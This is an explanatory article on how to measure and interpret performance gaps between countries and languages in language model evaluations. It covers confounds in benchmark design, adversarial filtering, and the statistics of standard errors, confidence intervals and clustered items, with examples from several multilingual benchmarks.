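# Measuring performance gaps between countries in language models: effect sizes and the comparability of country-specific evaluation sets

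## What a country gap is and what can produce it

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out written tasks. Researchers often compare how well one model does this for different countries. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about country A and 65 of 100 about country B. The difference of 15 percentage points is a country gap.

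An item is one question or task with the rule for scoring the answer. A country-specific evaluation set is a set of items about one country's facts, customs or norms, or one written for its people. Accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly, so 80 right answers out of 100 give an accuracy of 0.80, or 80%.

People measure country gaps because they suspect that models work less well for some populations than for others. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while the languages of poorer countries have little text online. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* warns that models may therefore be least accurate where information is already hard to get. A measured gap can help a developer decide where to collect more text, or help a public agency decide how far to rely on a model in its country.

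### Three claims that a gap might support

A reader who sees a model score 80% for country A and 65% for country B may conclude that the model serves users in B worse, that it knows less about B, or that cultural difference between A and B caused the gap. These are separate claims, since a model could know less about B's history and still draft letters as well for people in B as for people in A.

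To show that the model serves users in B worse, a researcher has to find out what people in B use it for. They may mostly want help with job applications or spreadsheets, which a set of questions about national holidays doesn't test. Good evidence would be a sample of the tasks that users in both countries bring to the model, with people in each country judging the results. Few evaluations come close to this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published sets of items with a scoring method) and found that fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

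Factual questions also miss much of what good service involves. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) lists nine cultural capabilities that researchers try to measure or improve in language systems. Textual knowledge about a culture is only one of them, and another is using language as people in that culture would expect. Korean has different levels of speech for different social relations, and *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that a reply can be grammatically correct and still sound awkward or too familiar to a Korean reader.

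The claim that the model knows less about B requires items that fairly sample the facts about each country and are about equally hard, and a way of asking that lets the model produce what it knows. It doesn't require a study of users. Psychologists who compare test scores across populations have long faced the same requirement. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) gives the example of an international geography test with the item "What is the capital of Poland?" Whether the item is biased depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from it. It works well for comparing how many pupils in each country know that fact, but badly as a measure of geographical knowledge in general, because pupils in central Europe live closer to Poland than pupils in Australia do.

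The same is true of the 15-point gap. Perhaps B's tax rules are more complicated than A's, so any representative sample of tax questions from B is harder. The lower accuracy still puts taxpayers in B at a disadvantage and is evidence that the model serves them worse, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has learned less about B's tax system than about A's.

Cultural difference is the hardest cause to establish, since A and B probably also differ in wealth, population, language and the amount of text about them online. A researcher would have to name the cultural feature at work (say, customs about who pays for a wedding), show that the two countries differ in it, and show that the model's errors follow that feature and not the scarcity of text about B. *Toward a New Generation of Cross-Cultural Research* calls for psychology studies of this kind, which link specific cultural ingredients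 to observed differences between countries. If the model's scores for B were just as far behind on arithmetic problems, which need no knowledge of any society, culture would be a poor explanation.

### Country, culture and language

Researchers often make the cultural claim without arguing for it, because they use a country or a language as a proxy for a culture. A country is a political unit with borders, laws and institutions. A culture consists of the customs, values and expectations that a group shares, and that group can be smaller than a country or extend across several. Many cultures may share one language.

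Spanish vocabulary varies by country, and so can the correct answer to a question asked in Spanish. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, uses a database in which local linguists recorded each country's everyday words. For a car, people in Spain mainly say *coche*, many Latin Americans prefer *carro*, and Argentines commonly use *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a patient in Buenos Aires or a community health worker in rural Oaxaca, and that health beliefs, clinical norms and resources differ between these places. The number to call for an ambulance also differs, with 112 used in Spain and 911 in Mexico.

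Spain also shows the reverse case, one country with several languages. Many of its people speak Catalan, Galician or Basque as well as Spanish. A model might answer a question about Spanish employment law correctly in Spanish but wrongly in Basque, so Spain's score would depend on which language the researcher chose.

A country also contains more than one culture. Oh and colleagues discuss the observation that ChatGPT tends to frame gun control around individual liberty, which many people consider a typically American position. But large numbers of Americans put public safety first, and a test item that accepted only the liberty-based answer as "American" would misrepresent them.

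Language is a practical stand-in for country or culture because every question is in some language, whereas users seldom state the health system, local guidelines or beliefs behind their question. Using it this way is defensible as long as researchers draw conclusions only about what they varied. Comparing Spanish with Hindi questions gives evidence about languages, and comparing items about Mexico with items about India gives evidence about countries, but neither comparison is evidence about cultures without further argument.

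### What can produce the 15 points

The most obvious cause of a gap is that the model knows less about one country than the other. If it learned from plenty of text about A and little about B, it will have picked up fewer facts about B, and a fair test will reflect this. At least five other things can also lower B's score, and several may act at once.

One possible cause of a gap is item difficulty. Country A's set may ask for the capital city while country B's asks for the founding year of a small town. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) found this kind of imbalance in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Of its 128 questions about Colombia, 117 ask for the founding date of a municipality, and the audit traced those 117 to a single contributor. Anyone who used the 128 items as Colombia's set would mostly be measuring recall of municipal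 dates. OpenAI also selected questions partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had trouble with them. If B's set is filtered this way and A's is not, B's accuracy will fall regardless of what the model knows about B.

The query language, in which the researcher presents the item to the model, can have a similar effect. A's items may be in English and B's in a language that the model handles poorly. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) therefore separates knowledge of a nation's facts from the ability to express them in that nation's main language. Oh and colleagues, however, warn that a gap may come from weak cultural competence, from properties of the language, or from a combination that no one can separate.

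Answer format matters because some formats reward guessing. Suppose the model knows the answers to 65 of the 100 items in each set. If B's items require it to write out the answer, it scores 65%. If A's items offer four options each, blind guessing on the other 35 will add about nine correct answers, for a score of 74%. Format alone would then account for nine of the 15 points. Kawasaki asks about regional words both through yes-or-no questions and through lists from which the model picks every word that applies, and notes that a general tendency to answer yes or no can affect results on the yes-or-no questions. A model may also have the right content but fail to follow a strict answer layout, so Bean and colleagues advise testing that skill separately.

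Even with the same questions and format, the scoring rule may affect the countries differently. Exact matching, which accepts only the answer in the key, was the most common method in the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. If the key for an Argentine item lists only *auto*, a model that answers *coche* gets no credit, although Argentines also use that word. If the model gives 72 acceptable answers about B and the key rejects seven of them, the recorded accuracy is 65%, and almost half of the gap comes from the key.

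The remaining cause is chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise due to the particular items in a set from noise in the model's own answers. A different 100 questions about B would have given a somewhat different score. The same 100 questions might also give a different score if asked again, because many systems choose their words partly at random. A paper on software for analysing evaluations, *evalci* (2026), points out that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

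These causes can have opposite effects on the measured gap. Easy items can hide a real lack of knowledge about B, in which case the true difference is larger than 15 points. Van de Vijver and Tanzer add that bias depends on the groups being compared and is not a fixed property of a test. An item that is unfair between German and Japanese test-takers may be fair between Germans and Danes, so a set checked for A and B needs to be checked again for A and C.

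### Standard deviation, standard error and the logit

Chance is the easiest of these causes to quantify. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average. If each correct answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40.

The standard error measures something else, namely how far the accuracy itself would typically move if the researchers drew a fresh set of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a set as random draws from a much larger pool of possible items. If the draws are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, n:

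standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 items, the standard error is 0.40/10 = 0.04, or four percentage points. With 400 items, the standard deviation is still 0.40, because the answers are as mixed as before, but the standard error drops to two points. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) makes the same distinction with blood sugar readings from 36 people, which have a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL and an average with a standard error of 5 mg/dL.

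Confusing the standard error with the standard deviation can seriously distort an effect size, since many effect sizes are calculated by dividing a difference by a standard deviation. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a paper on errors in sports science, describes a case in which researchers divided a gain in squat strength by the standard error of 1.7 kg instead of the standard deviation of 7.7 kg. They obtained an effect size of 14.1 rather than the correct 3.1.

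The other causes can still produce a gap when the standard error is small. With 10,000 items for country A, the standard error would be only 0.4 points, but country B's items could still be harder or in a language that the model handles badly.

Difficulty is measured on a different scale, the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Columbia Public Health's *Rasch Modeling* calculates it by dividing the share correct by the share wrong and taking the logarithm. A's accuracy of 80% gives odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4 and a logit of 1.39. B's accuracy of 65% gives odds of about 1.86 and a logit of 0.62, so the gap is 0.77 logits. As *The Length of a Logit* explains, an increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.718. A gap of 0.77 logits therefore means that the odds of a correct answer are a little more than twice as high for A as for B.

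Percentage scores are compressed near 0% and 100%, and the logit scale corrects for this. Going from 65% to 80% covers 0.77 logits, while going from 83% to 98%, also 15 points, covers about 2.3. The Rasch model, a standard model of test-taking, also uses this scale. It sets the logit of the probability of a correct answer equal to the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. If all the items within a set were equally hard, a language model's score would fall from 80% to 65% whether its ability was 0.77 logits lower on B's items or those items were 0.77 logits harder.

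## How country-specific sets are built and what each design allows one to compare

Knowing how researchers built two sets helps a reader judge whether a score gap between them reflects a weaker model or harder items. Researchers build most country-specific sets by translating the same items into many languages, filling in one question template for each country, asking local authors to write new items, or taking questions from the country's existing exams. Each design keeps some things constant and lets others vary. Anything that varies with the country and also affects the score is a confound, a rival explanation for the gap.

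### Translating the same items

Parallel sets contain the same items for each language or country. Researchers usually translate English items by machine or by hand, have native speakers correct the translations, and drop items that do not work in every language. Global MMLU, for example, offers a largely American set of exam questions in 42 languages.

Translating a question set keeps the content, scoring key and number of answer options the same, while the query language and translation quality vary. If a model scores 80% on such items in Spanish and 65% in Basque, harder subject matter can't be the reason. The design therefore suits comparisons between languages. It is much less useful for comparing countries, because a question about the US Supreme Court is still about the United States when translated into Hindi.

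Researchers can limit this problem by choosing culture-agnostic items, which need no knowledge of a particular society, over culture-specific ones. Even a culture-agnostic item may change in translation. Global PIQA, which presents commonsense questions in 141 language varieties, reports that at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve", which spoiled a question about sugar. The Ekpeye version omits two questions about compass directions because Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no terms for north, south, east or west.

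Poor translation can create a gap by itself. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) measured this effect by comparing human translations with Google Translate's for questions in 31 languages. All 11 models tested scored lower on the machine translations, by 2% to 34% of their score on the human ones. The estimated difficulty of individual languages changed by up to 12 points. If Google Translate handles Spanish better than Basque, using it could produce most of a 15-point gap between them even if the model is equally good at both languages.

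### Filling in one template for each country

A template is a question with a blank for the country's name, such as "What is the capital of ___?" The researcher picks the templates and the countries, then takes the answers from a database or asks residents for them. WorldBench takes its answers from official statistics, while BLEnD collects them from people in different countries, using the same questions about everyday life. Kawasaki's study of Spanish vocabulary also fits this design because its questions have the same form for every country.

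The wording, type of fact and answer format are the same for every country, so the comparison is fair but narrow. A researcher can say that a model answers questions about capital cities or unemployment rates more accurately for country A than for country B, but not that it is more accurate about country A in general.

One template can also produce questions of unequal difficulty. Suppose it asks for a common word for "car" in each country. Of the words *coche*, *carro*, *auto* and *automóvil*, three are common in Argentina, but only *coche* is common in Spain. A model that picks one of the four at random will be right 75% of the time for Argentina and 25% of the time for Spain, a 50-point gap that comes only from the number of correct options.

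Numerical answers have a similar problem. Suppose a template asks for a country's population and the researcher accepts any answer within 5% of the true figure. A model whose information is two years old will pass for a country whose population grows by 0.2% a year. It will fail for one that grows by 3% a year, because the old figure is almost 6% too low, even though its information about both countries was equally good when the developer collected it.

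Missing data can hide a gap. Researchers have to leave out countries without reliable statistics, and these may well be countries with little coverage in the models' training data.

### Asking local authors to write the items

Local authors can write questions about things that an English set would not contain, such as local wedding customs. The result is a non-parallel set, in which each country or language has different items. This is the most natural way to test how a model handles material that matters in one place, but it is a weak basis for comparing places because the authors also decide how hard each country's questions are.

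Using the same procedure in every language reduces the differences between question writers. Hupkes and Bogoychev took passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated each passage from 1 (specific to speakers of the language) to 5 (known worldwide), and the researchers discarded those rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote challenging questions with one short answer. Other annotators reviewed the questions, and two more people answered them to check the answer key. The final set has 500 questions per language.

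These steps ensure that every language has local topics and checked answers, but they don't match the questions for difficulty across languages. One language's popular pages may be about famous footballers and another's about minor television actors. Two question authors may also disagree about what counts as challenging.

MultiLoKo also contains English questions translated into the other 30 languages, so researchers can compare results on local and translated questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that switching between the two changed some languages' scores by up to 15 points on average across models, and by up to 22 points for individual models. The ranking of the models stayed the same. Researchers could therefore use either kind of question to choose the best of these models, but might reach different conclusions about which language most needs work.

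### Global PIQA, a set with both designs

More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed to Global PIQA, which has a non-parallel and a parallel part. The non-parallel part has 100 items for each of 136 language varieties. Each item gives a situation and two possible solutions, one of them correct.

Dozens of groups wrote these items, using different methods. One Hindi group wrote items in English, translated them with Google Translate and corrected the result. A Yoruba author adapted some items from an older English set and wrote others directly in Yoruba. An Indonesian group had ChatGPT draft items and then edited them by hand. Three Korean speakers wrote items about games, food and military service.

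The organisers removed about 2,000 of the 31,000 submitted items because they were off-topic or far too easy. They then chose 100 per language, taking culture-specific items first. Some groups had supplied few of these, so the share of culture-specific items ranges from 3% in Canadian French to 100% in Korean. Many items that mention a local dish or custom can also be solved without knowing that dish or custom.

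The datasets also varied in quality. Two submitted datasets often had reversed answer keys, and native speakers found 22 Malayalam items that made no sense. The organisers corrected or replaced the faulty items. In tests covering 12 of the language varieties, 15 native speakers averaged 95% accuracy, so a model that scores in the mid-90s may have little room to improve.

The organisers acknowledge that the difficulty of this split varies substantially between languages, and they built the parallel split to allow direct comparison. Two English speakers wrote 109 questions that avoid local references. Gemini models translated them, native speakers corrected the translations, and 103 questions remained. The parallel split covers 131 language varieties and gives four options per question.

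The strongest closed models average over 90% on both splits. The best open-weight model tested, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averages 82.4% on the parallel split and 84.9% on the non-parallel one. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing would give 25% on the parallel split, which has four options per question, and 50% on the non-parallel split, which has two. Allowing for chance, Gemma does better on the parallel split.

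On the parallel split, Gemma averages 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. The largest differences are between individual languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scores 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye, a gap of 68 points. The other six closed models have gaps of 66 to 79 points between their best and worst languages.

The Ekpeye result is good evidence of a language gap, because the questions are the same and 32% is not far above guessing. Translation errors may account for a little of the gap. Native speakers changed about 274 characters per item in Ekpeye, compared with an average of 25 across all languages, so some errors could remain. But the need for so many corrections also confirms that Gemini handles Ekpeye badly. The 68-point gap is an extreme case, since the best available model reaches at least 90% in all but six of the languages.

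Differences between a language's scores on the two splits are harder to interpret. The best score in Lingala, spoken in central Africa, falls from 92% on the parallel split to 72% on the non-parallel one. The organisers take this as a sign that models know less about the culture than about the language. Guessing can't explain the fall, since the non-parallel questions have two options and are easier to guess, but harder questions or errors in the answer key could.

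Results for Isoko, another Nigerian language, suggest that the difference between splits does not separate cultural knowledge from language ability. The best score rises from 60% on the parallel split to 96% on the non-parallel one. If this difference did separate the two, models would know Isoko culture well but struggle with the language, which is unlikely because the cultural questions are in Isoko too. The local questions were probably easier, and having only two options probably helped. In Sundanese, spoken in Indonesia, the best model got 30 of the 100 non-parallel items wrong, but only six of the 100 are culture-specific, so at least 24 of its errors must have a cause other than missing knowledge of Sundanese culture.

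### Keeping only the items that models fail

With any design, researchers may select draft items that existing models get wrong, as OpenAI partly did for SimpleQA. This practice, called adversarial filtering, leaves room to measure progress, but it can also create false gaps between countries, languages or models.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a set of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, written in 12 languages (counting Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English) by 261 experts. For each question, an expert listed what a good answer should contain and gave each item a weight. Another model checks the answer against this list, and the score is the weighted share of the items it contains. OpenAI tried the draft questions on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models failed to answer acceptably.

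Such a filter can reverse the order of a model's scores in two languages, as an invented example shows. Suppose experts write 300 questions in Hindi and 300 in Telugu. An old model correctly answers 240 of the Hindi questions and 150 of the Telugu ones, so the filter leaves 60 in Hindi and 150 in Telugu. A new model correctly answers all the questions the old one did, plus 30 of the remaining Hindi questions and 90 of the remaining Telugu ones. On the full sets, it scores 90% in Hindi and 80% in Telugu. On the filtered sets, it scores 50% in Hindi and 60% in Telugu.

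The filtered scores measure how much the new model has improved in each language on questions the old one failed, not how well it does on the full set of questions the experts wrote. In IndQA, only some questions were filtered against GPT-5. If those were concentrated in certain languages, the filter was harder for those languages.

OpenAI warns that IndQA "is not a language leaderboard", because the questions differ between languages. Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, still compared scores across languages. It reported that GPT-5 scored around 45% in Hindi and did worst in Bengali and Telugu, and took this as evidence of gaps in the models. The difference may reflect a real weakness, but stricter experts or the filter could also have produced it.

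Removing questions that a model answers correctly also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, including 450 that both get right. If researchers keep only the 400 that the first model fails, it scores 0% on them. The second model answers 150 of the 400 correctly and scores about 38%, although the two were equally good on the full set. IndQA's filter is milder because it could keep a question that one of the models answered well. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that the procedure could disadvantage its own models against those of other companies.

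OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track improvement within a family of models. This works best for models that were not used to filter the questions. OpenAI used GPT-4o to help filter them, which lowered GPT-4o's score, so the improvement from GPT-4o to a later model will look larger than it would on an unfiltered set.

Experiments on English data have found the same effects. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with each of 18 models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Model rankings changed with the choice of filtering model, and scores fell most for models that shared a base with it.

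Phang and colleagues also found that the surviving items included an unusually large share on which human annotators disagreed. A model will often "fail" an item whose answer key is wrong or disputed. If customs vary more by region in country B than in country A, a filter could therefore fill B's set with questions on which local people would also disagree.

Filtering changes the topics a set covers as well as its difficulty. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that filtering can remove all the questions that test a skill if the filtering model performs that skill well. If that model answered questions about Indian cinema well and questions about temple architecture badly, filtering would remove most of the film questions, and the remaining set would no longer be a fair sample of Indian culture.

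Researchers also cannot assume that a set filtered against one model is equally hard for others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on legal multiple-choice items, showing them the answer options without the question. The researchers filtered the items until Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly only 20% of the time. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still got 52% right. Two countries' sets filtered against different models could therefore differ in difficulty for any model tested later.

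Filtering distorts language comparisons less when every language receives the same remaining items. Global PIQA used this approach for a small number of questions in its parallel split, chosen because at least one leading model had failed them.

### Using a country's own examinations

Researchers build some country-specific sets from official examinations, which provide many questions with published answer keys. They collect the exam papers, split them into individual questions, check the answer keys and discard damaged questions. The exams may serve the same general purpose in each country, but they usually differ in level, subjects, language and layout.

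In *EuraGovExam*, Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026) applied this design to civil service exams from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. They cut 8,000 multiple-choice questions out of official documents and showed each one to 28 models as an image, accompanied only by a text instruction on how to state the answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 96.1% of Taiwan's questions correctly and 31.3% of Japan's, a gap of 64.8 points, though another table in the paper lists 97.5% and 29.6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that "nation/script" influences performance more than subject does.

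Harder exams could also explain the lower scores in some regions. The Japanese, Korean, Taiwanese and Indian questions come from official papers, though some of Japan's are sample problems, while the EU's recruitment office publishes only sample questions. The *EuraGovExam* website also lists a question about Catalan building rules under "EU", which seems inconsistent with that source. Kim and colleagues don't match the exams by grade of post or by how well human candidates did, and they acknowledge that difficulty differs between regions.

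But difficulty can explain only a small part of Gemini 3 Pro's 65-point gap. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 95.5% on Taiwan's questions and 87.6% on Japan's, using the same images, and GPT-5's scores were almost the same. Both models scored only seven or eight points lower on Japan's exam, so most of Gemini 3 Pro's gap must come from something specific to that model or to how the researchers ran it.

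Exam difficulty is a more plausible explanation for India's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 all scored between 68% and 70% on the Indian questions, well below their scores for the other four regions. Indian questions also made up 30 of the 50 that none of the 28 models answered correctly, though they were only about an eighth of the set. Either a harder exam or gaps in the models' knowledge would produce this pattern. Poor scans or mistakes in the answer key might account for some of the questions that every model failed.

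The mix of subjects is another confound. Gemini 3 Pro's scores by subject range from 29% to 89%, so a region with many questions in the model's weak subjects would get a low score. The mix of regions may also affect the subject scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% in the subject where Gemini 3 Pro scored 29%, and the low figure could mean that many of the questions came from Japan. Scores for each region within each subject would help to distinguish these effects, but Kim and colleagues don't publish them. They say that a two-way analysis of variance, a method for separating the effects of two factors, partly deals with the problem, but they give no results from it.

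Kim and colleagues favour an explanation based on the images. Japanese papers may contain vertical text and small pronunciation marks beside the characters, which a model could misread, and Gemini 3 Pro might be especially likely to do so. The scoring rule is another possible explanation. A model had to finish with its answer in a fixed format and within a length limit. The researchers counted a missing or badly formatted answer as wrong, so a model that knew the solution but ran out of space would get no credit.

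Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 73.3% on Taiwan's questions and 7.1% on Japan's. The questions have four or five options, so random guessing would give at least 20%. A score of 7% suggests that the model often gave no answer that the scoring program could read. Kim and colleagues treat scores below chance as a sign of answer-reading errors or failed comprehension, yet they cite this model's 66-point gap as further evidence of a regional effect. Counting the missing answers for each region would show how much of the gap comes from scoring.

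The number of options probably differs by region too. The paper's average chance level of 23.7% implies that about a quarter of the questions have five options rather than four. Japan supplies 2,048 of the 8,000 questions, almost exactly that share. If these are the five-option questions, random guessing would score five points lower on Japan's exam than on the others, again far too little to explain the gap.

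Kim and colleagues compared how much each model's scores varied across five regions and across 17 subjects. Averaged over the models, the variance across regions was 2.5 times as large as the variance across subjects. This ratio is a fair description of the dataset, but it doesn't show why scores vary more by region, because each region has its own exams, language, script, page layout and mix of subjects.

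The ten errors that Kim and colleagues examined closely also don't establish whether low scores come from trouble reading the page. They attribute six to the script or layout, including one on a Japanese physics problem about a projectile on a slope. But according to the project's website, the model read that problem correctly and then applied the formula for flat ground. Kim and colleagues propose a better test for future work, giving models the same questions as text or in English translation. If Gemini 3 Pro's score on Japan's exam rose from 31% to nearly 90% with typed Japanese text, trouble reading the page would be the likely cause of the low score.

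Exams are better suited to comparing models on one country's paper, as long as each model can answer in the required form. Where officials publish candidates' results, researchers can also compare a model with the people who sat the same exam. The table lists the main confound and a fair comparison for each design.

| Design | Main confound | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Translated parallel items | Quality of translation, including words with no equivalent | One model in different languages, on the same content |
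| One template for each country | Unequal difficulty of the facts and unequal numbers of accepted answers | One model's knowledge of that type of fact in different countries |
| Items by local authors | Authors' choice of topics and difficulty, and any adversarial filter | Different models on one country's set, if none of them helped to filter it |
| Existing examinations | Exam level, subject mix and page layout | Different models, or a model and human candidates, on the same exam |

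## Computing a gap and its uncertainty

A country gap is a model's accuracy on one country's evaluation set minus its accuracy on another's. Estimating how much chance could have changed the result is harder, because the right formula depends on whether the two sets share items and whether items within a set resemble one another.

### From two accuracies to an interval

When the two sets hold different items, Miller combines their standard errors by adding the squares and taking the root:

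gap = p_A − p_B

standard error of the gap = √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

If a model scores 80% on 100 items about country A and 65% on 100 items about country B, the gap is 15 points and its standard error is 6.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the gap, from about 3 to 27 points. If researchers drew new items many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the gap for the whole pool of possible items.

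Parallel sets allow a narrower interval, because the researcher can subtract the scores item by item. Suppose the model answers 60 of 100 shared items correctly in both languages, 20 only in A's language, 5 only in B's and 15 in neither. The scores are still 80% and 65%. With u and v as the shares it answers correctly only in A's language and only in B's, the formula becomes:

standard error of the paired gap = √((u + v − gap²)/n)

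This gives a standard error of 4.8 points and an interval from about 6 to 24. The estimate is more precise because items that are easy or hard in both languages no longer add noise to the comparison. Miller derives the method for two models answering the same questions, but the arithmetic is the same for one model answering in two languages.

The same overlap makes an average over languages less certain. MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, for 2,500 questions in all. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when he treated the 2,500 questions as independent, and 1.62 points when he allowed for answers to translations of the same problem tending to be right or wrong together.

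Multiple-choice items need a correction for guessing. If c is the accuracy that blind guessing would give, the corrected score is:

(p − c)/(1 − c)

Correcting for chance lowers Gemma's Global PIQA scores from 82.4% to 76.5% with four options and from 84.9% to 69.8% with two, so the order reverses. The standard error must also be divided by 1 − c, where c is chance accuracy, so it doubles for two-option items. When both sets have the same number of options, the correction increases the gap and its standard error by the same factor, so the strength of the evidence does not change.

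The correction assumes that a model either can identify the right answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two wrong options out of four will guess correctly half the time, and the formula will count some of those correct guesses as knowledge.

### Ten countries in XL-SafetyBench

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. Its cultural half has 100 scenarios for each of ten countries, in one main language per country. In each scenario, a speaker asks for help with an ordinary task and mentions, as a side detail, something that would offend people in that country or break its law. In Türkiye, for example, many people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away, so in one group of scenarios the speaker plans to do so without knowing this. The model gets credit if it notices the problem without being asked about it.

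To find such sensitivities, Choi and colleagues had a language model search the web and draft a short request that violated each one. A second model screened the candidates, and two native speakers per country ranked them. The final 20 for each country consist of five legal risks and three sensitivities from each of five other categories, such as food, funerals and gift-giving. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote longer scenarios around each sensitivity. Another model checked that the scenarios were natural and suitably tricky, and the native speakers chose the best five.

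The ten leading models tested on every country came out between April 2025 and March 2026 and are at least a generation older than today's. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which two of them detected the sensitivity, and the average for all ten.

| Country | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 85.0 | 90.0 | 69.5 |
| South Korea | 75.0 | 89.0 | 59.8 |
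| Indonesia | 64.0 | 82.0 | 52.9 |
| Germany | 67.0 | 70.7 | 51.6 |
| Japan | 66.0 | 81.0 | 51.5 |
| Spain | 57.0 | 73.0 | 47.2 |
| France | 58.0 | 67.0 | 46.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 57.0 | 81.0 | 44.1 |
| Türkiye | 52.0 | 64.0 | 38.5 |
| India | 63.0 | 63.0 | 37.7 |

The United States has the highest score for eight of the ten models and South Korea for the other two. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model answered the same 100 scenarios per country. If the American scenarios were easier, that would raise all ten models' US scores, so averaging over models does not remove that error.

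GPT-5.2 judged the responses. To check its judgments, one native speaker in each of seven countries labelled 50 responses, and its judgments matched 87.6% of the 350 labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

That is good agreement, but the judge and the human still differed on about one response in eight. If the judge has a 12.4% error rate in both directions and in every country, it will shrink every gap by about a quarter, so a true gap of 13 points will show up as 10. A judge that is stricter in one language than another could also create a gap. The check used only 50 responses per country, so it could easily miss a ten-point difference in the judge's accuracy between two countries, and it did not include France, Indonesia or Türkiye. Choi and colleagues simulated random judging errors and found that the ranking of models barely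 changed, but they note that this does not rule out systematic bias.

### The gap between the United States and South Korea

GPT-5.4 detected the sensitivity in 85 American scenarios and 75 Korean ones. If all the scenarios are independent, the ten-point gap has a standard error of 5.6 points and a 95% interval from about −1 to 21 points. The data are therefore compatible with either no American advantage or a large one.

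The interval applies to similar scenarios beyond these 200. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. GPT-5.4 did better for the United States on the 200 fixed scenarios, where the only uncertainty comes from any variation in its own answers. A claim about American and Korean sensitivities in general also has to allow for the scenarios that the researchers could have written instead. That wider population is not clearly defined here, because the annotators picked the sensitivities they ranked highest and did not draw them at random.

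The formula also relies on an approximation that works poorly with few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval for a single score contained the true value only about 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions.

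The choice of interval formula matters most near 0% and 100%. Mistral Large 3 identified the sensitivity in three of the 100 Turkish scenarios. The usual formula gives an interval from −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative values, while the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. For GPT-5.4's gap between the United States and South Korea, a method that combines the two Wilson intervals again gives about −1 to 21 percentage points. The larger problem with that interval is the assumption that the scenarios are independent.

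### Five scenarios about one sensitivity

Each country has 100 scenarios, five for each of 20 sensitivities. A model that has never learned about the Turkish attitude to bread will probably miss all five bread scenarios, but those five failures reflect only one missing piece of knowledge.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 when scenarios about the same sensitivity are no more alike in their results than any others, and 1 when the model always gets all five right or all five wrong. For groups of m items, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

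design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five scenarios per sensitivity, the design effect is 1 + 4ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the standard error grows by a factor of √3, from 5.6 to 9.7 points. The interval for the gap widens to about −9 to 29 points. Each country's 100 scenarios carry as much information as about 33 independent ones.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent scenarios per country | 95% interval for the ten-point gap |
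|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | −1 to 21 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 45 | −6 to 26 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 33 | −9 to 29 |
| 0.74 | 4.0 | 25 | −12 to 32 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20 | −15 to 35 |

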